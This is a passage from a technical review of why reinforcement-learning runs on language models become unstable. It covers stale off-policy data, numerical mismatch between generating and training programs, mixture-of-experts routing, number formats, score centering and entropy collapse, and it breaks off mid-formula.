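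VCPO did far worse on the two larger models than its developers' results suggest. TIC-GRPO's success is just as surprising, because it follows essentially the same rule as MIS with whole-answer weights, and Huang and colleagues found that MIS could discard nearly every answer at a lag of only 12.

M2PO has also had mixed results. It worked at a lag of 256 for Zheng and colleagues, but failed at lags of 10 and 12 for Huang and colleagues, where it sometimes removed almost every token it was meant to select from. Huang and colleagues suggest that mixing lags may have caused the failure. Their system, like PipelineRL, combined data with different lags in each batch, whereas Zheng and colleagues used data with an almost constant lag.

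Results vary most for CISPO. Shen and colleagues used it to train a mixture-of-experts model with eight updates per batch, and the run collapsed at around step 280. They blame CISPO's lack of control over whole-answer weights. But ScaleRL's mixture-of-experts run also used CISPO and did not collapse, so the formula alone cannot explain the failure. When Zheng and colleagues compared methods at a lag of 256, most of the alternatives they tried, including CISPO and TOPR, were unstable and tended to break down early.

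Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the competing methods, and their own method performed best. Like Zheng and colleagues, Shen and colleagues used the rival methods' published settings, which may suit a different lag, model or training system. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that a method can fail under some settings than that it fails under all of them.

Shen and colleagues also varied the age of the data when training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They made between 4 and 64 updates from each batch, so the oldest data was between 3 and 63 updates old. VESPO's training reward followed almost the same curve at every setting, but its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 70.0 per cent with 4 updates to 61.8 with 64. GSPO's accuracy fell from 59.9 to 47.6 and GRPO's from 54.0 to 48.6. Better weights therefore raised accuracy at every age, but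 accuracy still fell when the data was older. GSPO collapsed suddenly at around step 1,200 even with 4 updates per batch, the freshest data in the series.

Another experiment raises the question of whether the importance weights correct anything. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GRPO with and without importance weights on GSM8K, using several off-policy schedules and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The versions performed almost identically as long as they kept clipping, while plain REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. With a clipping range of 0.2, most tokens that remain after clipping have weights close to 1, so replacing those weights with exactly 1 changes little. In such a setting, the weights are useful mainly for deciding which tokens to leave out. At larger lags, more tokens have weights far from 1, so the choice of formula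 should matter more.

Noisy updates can also end a run when the data is fresh. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trained Qwen2.5-7B fully on-policy on problems that required several rounds of tool use. The gradient surged and the methods they compared collapsed, except their own, which uses a baseline designed to reduce variance. Huang and colleagues measured an effective sample size ratio of only 0.55 for fresh data in a similar tool-use task with the same model. Since the data was fresh, the loss of almost half the effective sample could come from a disagreement between the generating and training programs, but not from lag.

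## The view that numerical differences between two programs are the cause

Training can be off-policy even when the newest weights generate every rollout, because the generating and training programs can compute different token probabilities from the same weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed this out after comparing vLLM, a widely used generating program, with the training program FSDP. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. A synchronous system removes the lag between the weights used for generation and those being trained, but not this difference in probabilities, which some researchers think can end a run by itself.

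Lu (2025), in *LLM-RL Training Stability*, splits the importance weight of a token accordingly:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} \times \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training program computes with the weights that generated the rollout. The ratio $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ measures the numerical mismatch, and $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures the effect of later updates. If the mismatch makes a token look 10 per cent more likely and later updates make it 20 per cent more likely, its weight is 1.32. Many implementations of GRPO use only $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so they correct for lag but ignore the mismatch.

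### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training. BF16 can represent 2 and 2.015625 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0078125, half that gap, to 2 gives 2 after rounding, and adding it again still gives 2. But adding the two copies of 0.0078125 together first gives 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

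A language model computes long sums of this kind in every layer. GPUs split each sum into parts, and the routine that computes it, called a kernel, determines the order of the additions. Generating programs and training programs use different kernels because the former add one token at a time to many rollouts, while the latter process whole rollouts at once. The order can also change within the generating program as the batch size changes. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, kernels mostly divide the work between rollouts when batches are large, and divide it more within each rollout when they are small.

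Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* lists other steps in the computation that depend on how busy the server is. The lengths of the other texts in a batch affect where the GPU splits its attention sums, and the size of a message between GPUs affects how they combine their results. The same model can therefore give a token different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one.

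The size of the errors depends on the number format. BF16 uses 8 bits for range and 7 for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, uses 5 and 10, so its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) estimates that rounding errors from separate layers partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of layers. A model with 28 layers would have about 5.3 times the error of a single layer.

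Rare tokens suffer most. The model first computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and then converts these scores into probabilities. If $\delta_v$ is the error in the logit of token $v$, the error in the logarithm of the probability of token $a$ is approximately

$$\delta_a - \sum_v \pi(v)\,\delta_v.$$

The two terms nearly cancel when $a$ has a probability close to 1, because its own error then makes up nearly all of the sum, but they don't cancel when $a$ is rare. If no logit is off by more than 0.05, the error in the log-probability is at most about 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.99, but it can reach about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.001.

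*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) identifies the same weakness and proposes excluding the least likely tokens at each position, so that the model trains only on a "safe" part of the vocabulary. Lu adds that external tools often return text unlike what the model knows, which leads the model to generate more rare tokens. This may be why runs with several rounds of tool use collapse so often.

### How mixture-of-experts models magnify the difference

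In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores the experts in each layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this selection turns a tiny numerical error into a large one. Suppose two experts compete for the last place, and the generating program scores them 1.3001 and 1.3000. If the training program computes 1.2999 for the first and the same score as before for the second, it chooses the second instead. The token then passes through a different sub-network, which can substantially change the probabilities of the next token.

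Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then passed the same text through the training program. About 10 per cent of the routers' choices differed between the two programs, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

They measured the effect on token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which has no separate experts to choose between. The mixture-of-experts model also had about ten times as many tokens whose probability in one program was more than twice that in the other.

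The proposed remedy is *routing replay*, or R3. The generating program records which experts it used for each token, and the training program uses the same ones. The training program still computes how much each expert contributes, so the router can keep learning. R3 halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value, and slowed training by about 3 per cent. Routing differences therefore account for most of the extra mismatch in this model. R3 does not remove the ordinary rounding errors.

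In one of their training set-ups, with eight updates per batch, plain GRPO without replay collapsed at step 120, while GSPO without replay did not. So different routing alone doesn't always cause a collapse. These runs also used data up to seven updates old, so they don't isolate the numerical effect.

Replay also becomes harder with newer models. GLM-5.2 has a component that selects which earlier tokens each position attends to. According to Fireworks AI, this selection can also differ between the programs, and replaying it isn't practical. verl's *Adding DeepSeek V4 support*, a guide for a training library, describes another problem with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose first three expert layers use a fixed table instead of learned scores. If the training program leaves these layers out of its list, it applies every recorded choice to the wrong layer, even though the data has the right format.

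Lu reports a different diagnosis by the developers of the coding model KAT-Coder. They found that when the generating program computes the same probabilities repeatedly, the variance of the results is about a hundred times higher in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. They attribute the instability more to this random noise than to any constant difference between the programs. To reduce the noise, they compute each token's probability eight times with the generating program and use the average as the old policy's probability. In their experiments with Qwen3-235B-A22B, runs using two common ways of obtaining that probability crashed after 60 to 80 steps, while runs using the average kept improving.

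### Collapse without stale data

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for the numerical explanation in *When Speed Kills Stability*, a post about work at ByteDance. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on problems that required several rounds of tool use. Each batch had 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, and the learning rate was $10^{-6}$. In the on-policy runs, the trainer made one update from all 1,024 rollouts, and in the off-policy runs, it divided them into four portions of 256.

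The post shows four runs covering both versions. In each, the reward rose for a while, then the gradient suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. Standard remedies did not help. Since even the simpler on-policy runs failed, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the software instead of the learning algorithm.

Lu, summarizing this and related work, recommends tracking the KL divergence between the two programs, because a spike often comes before a collapse. Other warning signs are a sharp drop in the probability the training program assigns to the generated text, a growing gradient and abnormal swings in entropy. The typical size of the mismatch depended on the type of GPU.

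| GPU | KL divergence between the two programs |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

Lu also reports that a run could collapse on L20 GPUs and become stable at once when the developers resumed it from a saved copy on H20 GPUs. Changing the GPU does not make the data fresher, so this suggests that the arithmetic was the cause. But restarting alone can stabilize a run, as it did for Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with GSPO. A restart on the same L20 GPUs would have been the right comparison. Liu and colleagues have since narrowed each claim in their post to the runs that support it.

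Fireworks AI reports an even more direct comparison, in which it trained GLM-5.2 twice on arithmetic puzzles with the same algorithm and data but different numerics. In the ordinary run, the KL divergence between the two programs was about 0.013, and importance sampling and clipping discarded about 45 per cent of the tokens in every batch. Around step 20, the reward fell from about 0.9 to below 0.2. In the other run, the two programs gave identical probabilities, clipping discarded no tokens, and the reward stayed high throughout.

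Jiang's *IsoExec*, which describes a system for aligning the two programs, cites this comparison as evidence that mismatch can destabilize training. The comparison is striking, but it covers only one task and comes from a company that sells the aligned software. The ordinary run also had an unusually high KL divergence, more than eight times what Ma and colleagues measured in their mixture-of-experts model without replay.

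A KL divergence of 0.013 corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 16 per cent in a token's probability. With differences of that size, ordinary clipping limits would probably not remove 45 per cent of tokens, so the limits may have been tight. Losing so much data may have contributed to the collapse.

### More precise numbers

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) proposes the simplest remedy, which is to use FP16 instead of BF16 in both programs. FP16's three extra bits of precision make each rounding error about eight times smaller. The paper reports that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller.

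The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range, which means it cannot represent numbers above about 66,000 and rounds very small gradients to zero. Training programs handle the small gradients by multiplying the objective by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. BF16 became popular because it makes this step unnecessary. Qi and colleagues argue that BF16's wide range matters less in reinforcement learning, because earlier training has already settled the size of the numbers inside the model. They acknowledge that numbers in very large models may still exceed FP16's limit.

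Qi and colleagues tested both formats on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Since the model could solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should eventually reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on them. They made four updates from each batch and repeated the tests in two training libraries, VeRL and Oat.

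| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with token-level TIS | BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-answer MIS | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with whole-answer weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The methods compared performed almost identically in FP16. This suggests that much of the difference between weighting formulas in BF16 came from how well they handled numerical error. Whole-answer weights, which are usually too noisy, became practical because the two programs agreed more closely.

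Other models followed the same pattern. OctoThinker-3B, derived from Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but not in FP16. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and a 14-billion-parameter model also learned better in FP16.

In a separate test, Qi and colleagues kept the training program in BF16 and changed only the precision of the generating program. Runs lasted longer with more precise generation, and the run with 32-bit numbers was fully stable. This strengthens the case that numerical differences are the cause, because the training program still computed its gradients in BF16. However, generation with 32-bit numbers was nearly three times slower, so it isn't a practical remedy for large runs.

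The main tests ran on A100 GPUs, which had the largest mismatch in Lu's summary, so FP16 may help less on other hardware. FP16 also doesn't remove the effect of lag, and in the stress test by Huang and colleagues it only delayed the collapse.

### Matching the formats

Raising the precision of only one of the programs can make the problem worse. Hugging Face found this while testing an asynchronous version of GRPO on a very simple task, in which Qwen3-0.6B earned more reward for shorter answers. The best policy was to stop immediately. Any working method should learn this within a few steps, but the default settings failed.

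| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's calculations | Generating program | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |

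Hugging Face attributes the failure in the second row to *phantom clipping*. The log-probabilities that the 32-bit trainer and the BF16 generating program assigned to a token typically differed by about 0.076, which changes an importance weight of 1 to about 1.08 or 0.93. For some tokens, the difference is large enough to push the weight outside the clipping range. Clipping then blocks the update as if the policy had already changed. A synchronous trainer failed in the same way, so asynchrony was not the cause.

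The fifth row needs a different explanation because both programs used BF16. In that case, the trainer also stored its weights in BF16, and a typical update at that learning rate is too small to change them. BF16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged.

The same rounding creates a hidden kind of staleness when the trainer stores 32-bit weights and sends BF16 copies to the generating program. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight of 1 needs about 3,900 updates in the same direction before its BF16 copy changes, and a weight of 0.01 needs about 39. So even when the generating program has received the newest weights, many of its copies are unchanged.

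Formats with fewer bits can work if both programs use them. Many developers generate text in FP8, an 8-bit format, to save time and memory. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that combining FP8 generation with BF16 training caused a mismatch that grew with the size of the mixture-of-experts model. Using FP8 in both programs removed the part of the mismatch that came from the difference in formats, and training became more stable.

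### Identical arithmetic

Developers can also make the two programs agree to the last bit. This requires *batch invariance*, which means that the result for one text doesn't depend on how many other texts are in the batch or what they contain. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whether the batch contains one rollout or a hundred. The generating program then gives the same result for the same text in any batch, but the training program must also use the same order of addition and the same intermediate precision to match it.

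In *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams published an early open-source example of making the two programs' arithmetic identical. They checked every kernel that the programs use to compute probabilities, copied vLLM's versions into the training program, and wrote the matching gradient calculations. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics problems for 100 steps, alternating between generation and training. The run with identical arithmetic learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than the run with different kernels.

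IsoExec extends the idea to programs that split a model across GPUs in different ways. Splitting a sum over four GPUs instead of eight normally changes the order of addition. IsoExec always divides the sum into the same portions and adds them in the same order, whichever GPUs hold them. A shared list, called an execution contract, specifies every choice that affects rounding. Each program computes a digital fingerprint of the list, and matching fingerprints confirm that both follow the same rules.

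Matching kernels is not enough for some models. Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to ordinary attention, usually has one algorithm for processing a whole text and another for generating it token by token. The two are mathematically equivalent, but Jiang found differences of up to 0.25 in their outputs. IsoExec replaces them with a single calculation that rounds the same way in both cases.

Removing the mismatch doesn't always help within the first 50 steps. Jiang and the SkyRL team used IsoExec to remove it while training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 50 synchronous steps, and saw no meaningful improvement in reward. This is consistent with the GLM-5.2 result, because the damage may need more steps to build up or the original mismatch may have been too small to matter.

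Zhang and colleagues at Google obtained identical probabilities from separate generation and training programs on 64 TPU chips. They fixed the order of addition within and between chips, and had the trainer reuse the generating program's calculations. To locate any remaining differences, they compute each token's probability during generation, again when the generating program processes the finished text, and a third time in the training program. A difference between the first two values means the generating program is inconsistent with itself, while a difference between the last two means the mismatch is between the two programs.

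Exact agreement is now possible for some very large models too. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's chips, and for two of the three on AMD's as well. The paper combines it with an asynchronous training method called REINFORCE Zero.

### Errors that are not rounding

Some mismatches come from ordinary software faults. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes several that PipelineRL's developers at ServiceNow encountered when they moved to a rewritten version of vLLM. Early in the first run with the new version, the reward curve diverged from the old version's. The developers first suspected that the objective needed a better correction for off-policy data, but four changes to the software brought the curve back in line with the old one.

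The first fault was that the new version of vLLM recorded the model's probabilities before they were adjusted for drawing a token, while the trainer was designed to use the adjusted ones. Developers often make such adjustments, for example with a *temperature* setting that makes likely tokens more or less dominant. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. If vLLM records 0.8 for the likelier token and the trainer computes 0.94, the importance weight is about 1.18 even though the policy hasn't changed.

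Recording the adjusted probabilities removed the average error, but the training curves still differed. The developers then turned off two default settings. One stored intermediate results for text that several prompts share, and could reuse results from before a weight update. They also made vLLM pause to load new weights the way the old version did. Finally, they computed the output layer with 32-bit numbers, as the trainer already did. Khatri and colleagues found that this precision also raised the highest performance their baseline could reach.

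The developers tried batch invariance in a separate test, and it did not close the gap. It makes rounding consistent, but it cannot correct a program that records the wrong probabilities. The initial run with the new version also had a more persistent lag late in training, so the software problems had both distorted the probabilities and made the data staler. The developers conclude that software faults should be fixed before the objective is changed, because a correction in the objective can hide them.

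When the trainer sends updated weights for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to vLLM, they can load in the wrong arrangement without an error message. The verl guide therefore recommends turning off routing replay, making at least two updates, and comparing token probabilities from both programs. A large difference in this test points to a fault in the weights rather than in replay.

### Cancelling the drift

In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) leave the mismatch in place and remove what they consider its harmful effect. They start by asking why small numerical differences should make reinforcement learning fail when models can learn to imitate text from a completely different model without collapsing.

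They answer with a case in which every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Suppose that at some position the trainer gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the generating program gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Each time A appears, the update raises its logit in proportion to 0.5, and each time B appears, the update lowers A's logit by the same amount. The average push on A is

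$$0.55 \times 0.5 - 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.05,$$

so A becomes more likely for no reason except the mismatch.

If the generating program stayed fixed, the trainer would catch up with it and stop. But the generating program receives the trainer's new weights. If its errors keep favouring A, it moves ahead again after each transfer, so the trainer never catches up.

In general, if $s$ is the gradient of the logarithm of a token's probability and $\bar{s}$ is its average over tokens from the generating program, the expected update at a given position is

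$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar{s} + \text{Cov}_\mu(R, s),$$

where $R$ is the reward or advantage. The covariance measures which tokens lead to better rewards, so it contains what the model should learn. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call *drift*, pulls the trainer towards the generating program when the expected reward is positive and pushes it away when it is negative. Drift is zero when the two programs agree.

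GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group of answers, but not at each position within an answer. The expected advantage is positive after a good opening, because a correct answer is then more likely, and negative after a mistake. GRPO therefore reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it.

*Score centering* subtracts $\bar{s}$ from each token's gradient. In the example, A then counts for 0.45 and B for −0.55, and the average push is $0.55 \times 0.45 - 0.45 \times 0.55 = 0$. Exact importance weights would also cancel the drift, but they make updates noisier, and capping them brings part of the drift back.

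The method needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the program chose. Storing them for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. In their tests, this worked as well as the full calculation.

To test the method, they gave the generating program a slightly altered copy of Qwen3-0.6B's weights and kept the alteration fixed throughout the run. Token-level TIS remained stable with the smallest alteration but collapsed around step 180 with a larger one and step 40 with the largest. Only the versions with score centering trained stably with the largest alteration.

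They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base at progressively lower generation precision. With FP8, even uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps and reached 58 per cent accuracy on the training problems. When they also stored the KV cache in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 per cent and TIS 51. At the lowest precision, score centering reached 30 per cent, TIS 12, and every other method less than 5.

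In one experiment, the generating program received new weights only every 64 steps, so training used old data. PPO and DAPO did not collapse in this experiment, but they did under low-precision generation and under altered weights. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that clipping suits differences caused by policy updates but not those caused by numerical errors. On old data, score centering worked best when combined with TIS or MIS, because by itself it still measures the link between tokens and rewards under the old policy.

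Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch unusually severe because they couldn't afford long runs. They expect a milder mismatch to cause the same damage more slowly, which would explain why Microsoft AI saw runs diverge despite trying to minimize the mismatch. But their experiments do not show that ordinary rounding errors favour the same tokens for thousands of updates, as the fixed alteration did. If the errors are mostly random, as KAT-Coder's developers found, they would largely average out instead of accumulating.

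### Cause or symptom

Qi and colleagues found that every method that eventually collapsed in BF16 first showed a growing mismatch. Near the end, one program gave some tokens a probability close to 1 while the other gave them one close to 0, although both held the same weights. In stable runs the mismatch stayed within bounds. Since the number format did not change during a run, the model must have become more sensitive to rounding.

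*Beyond Precision* (2026) starts from this view and argues that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, rather than being fixed by the software, and that smaller updates keep it down. The paper therefore treats the mismatch as an optimization problem and proposes to control it by adjusting the learning rate during the run.

The two accounts are compatible if numerical errors bias the updates and the updates move the model to weights at which the errors are larger. More precise arithmetic and smaller updates would then both help. This also makes it harder to blame collapses on old data, because a lower learning rate reduces both the numerical mismatch and the distance between old and new policies. When Song and colleagues prevented a collapse by lowering the learning rate, either effect could have been responsible.

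## The view that the objective and the training data set the limit

On this view, the objective, the rewards and the choice of problems limit how far a run can improve, even if its rollouts are fresh and its two programs agree exactly. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If the model no longer tries different approaches, or if it always solves a problem or always fails, those differences disappear and leave no reward signal to train on.

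The best evidence for this view would be a run that stops improving even though all its data is on-policy, but few experiments include one. Most made several updates from each batch, so off-policy data may have contributed to the result.

### How exploration runs out

Researchers usually measure exploration by entropy. At one position in an answer, it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

where the sum covers every possible next token $a$. A model that is certain of the next token has zero entropy. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall towards zero. It differs from the collapse of a run, because the reward usually rises while entropy falls.

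Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that one update changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big),$$

where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the token's logit. Entropy therefore falls when the update favours tokens that are already likely, and rises when it favours rare ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. Raising the first token's logit by 0.5 increases its probability to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.39. Raising the second token's logit by the same amount increases the entropy to 0.60.

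In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. The process feeds itself:

1. The model mostly generates the approach it already favours.
2. That approach is often correct, so its tokens get positive advantages.
3. The update makes it more likely and the alternatives less likely.
4. The alternatives appear in fewer groups and have fewer chances to earn a reward.

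An approach that the model uses 1 per cent of the time is missing from 85 per cent of groups of 16 answers. The model cannot learn from those groups that the approach works, even if it is the only one that would solve a hard problem.

Clipping also affects entropy. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token in a correct answer can rise from a probability of 0.01 to only 0.012 before clipping stops it. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. The lower limit protects rare tokens in wrong answers by stopping their probability from falling too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

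Clipping can reduce entropy only when the data is off-policy, whereas the covariance effect also occurs with fresh data. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares one, two and four updates per batch in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy fell with ordinary clipping and rose when the upper limit was raised to 1.28. In both cases it changed faster with more updates per batch, so old data amplified the change in entropy, but the clipping limits determined its direction.

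### Groups that teach nothing

A group in which every answer earns the same reward gives zero gradient. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is uniform with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

A group of 16 attempts gives no gradient if all of them succeed or all of them fail. This almost never happens when the model solves the problem half the time, but it happens in 19 per cent of groups when the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and in 85 per cent when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The same applies to hard problems, so a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time also gives no gradient in 85 per cent of groups. As the model masters its training problems, a growing share of each batch is wasted, however fresh the rollouts are.

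DAPO deals with this by *dynamic sampling*, which discards uniform groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues leave uniform groups out of the average without replacing them. They also permanently drop any problem that the model has solved at least 90 per cent of the time, because a problem usually stays easy once it becomes easy. Both changes raised the fitted ceiling in their first tests. But putting uniform groups back into the full ScaleRL recipe changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error, so uniform groups alone did not set that recipe's limit.

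A larger training set does not necessarily help. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. Less diverse training sets did produce lower entropy.

### Does entropy determine the plateau?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families for 2,400 updates each. On average, 73 per cent of the total entropy loss and 76 per cent of the total accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 updates. By update 800, a third of the way through the run, both figures had passed 93 per cent.

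They found that one curve described the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ in all these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, accuracy is 0.47 at an entropy of 0.5, 0.58 at an entropy of 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 0.6 at zero entropy. On this account, a model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

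The fit does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then level off, so a flexible curve could link them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and with off-policy data. Their runs collected answers to 512 prompts at a time and trained on batches of 256, so they too used some answers generated before the latest model update.

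ScaleRL contains a counterexample to the view that entropy, model and data determine accuracy. Entropy followed almost the same path in the runs with 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update, yet the run with the larger batch scored much higher on separate tests at every stage.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also compared several methods for managing entropy and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71 per cent of MATH500 problems.

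Jin and colleagues added a reward for entropy that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. A run without the extra reward improved quickly but levelled off at a lower accuracy. A model can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy, and preserving entropy can raise the accuracy at which a run levels off. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy, but they are consistent with the idea that too little exploration can stall a run.

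### Protecting the tokens that drive the fall

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that act only on tokens with a high covariance between probability and advantage. *Clip-Cov* leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of the update. *KL-Cov* penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to using them, gives these accuracies (%) for Qwen2.5-32B.

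| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was only 2 percentage points.

Entropy can also rise too far. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes five versions of a model that learned to use a search engine. Entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the next two. Raising the upper clipping limit was not enough to fix the fourth. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts.

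### ProRL and its resets

ProRL's run lasted about 2,000 updates, took about 16,000 GPU-hours, and combined several ways of preserving exploration. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the recipe in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason in long answers, and trained it on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

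They raised the upper clipping limit to 1.4 and kept the lower one at 0.8. They generated rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, which makes likely tokens less dominant. At 0.6, training became unstable early. The higher temperature delayed the fall in entropy but didn't stop it, so they also kept GRPO's penalty on distance from the reference copy, with $\beta$ set to 0.0001.

As the model improves over a long run, it moves away from the reference copy, and this penalty grows until it holds back useful updates. Liu, Diao and colleagues therefore used occasional *hard resets*, in which they replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and cleared the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients.

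Training took eight runs. The first became unstable towards its end, and continuing it caused a sharp drop in the score on Codeforces programming problems. After a hard reset with no other change, the second run kept improving. The third ended when the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so the next two penalized answers that did not finish properly. Runs six and seven used 32 answers per prompt instead of 16, and run eight doubled the maximum text length to about 16,000 tokens.

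The final model gained about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming, 25 in science and 55 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain in logic came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had gotten wrong even on easy puzzles.

The second run is good evidence that a reset can restart a stalled run, since nothing else changed, but it does not show why. Liu, Diao and colleagues made four updates from each batch at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying the two gives $8 \times 10^{-6}$, well above the level at which Song and colleagues' Llama models collapsed under plain GRPO. Clearing the optimizer's averages could also interrupt the steady drift that Song and colleagues blame on old data. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with on-policy training.

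A later version of ProRL reached 3,000 steps and then levelled off. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training that model with 512 answers per prompt instead of 16. The model's mathematics score kept improving, while the score of a run that stayed at 16 fell.

They explain the difference by what happens to correct tokens that the model does not generate. When an update raises the probability of some tokens, it must lower that of others, which may include correct ones missing from the group. For a token with probability $p$, the expected size of the effect is proportional to

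$$p^2(1-p)^N,$$

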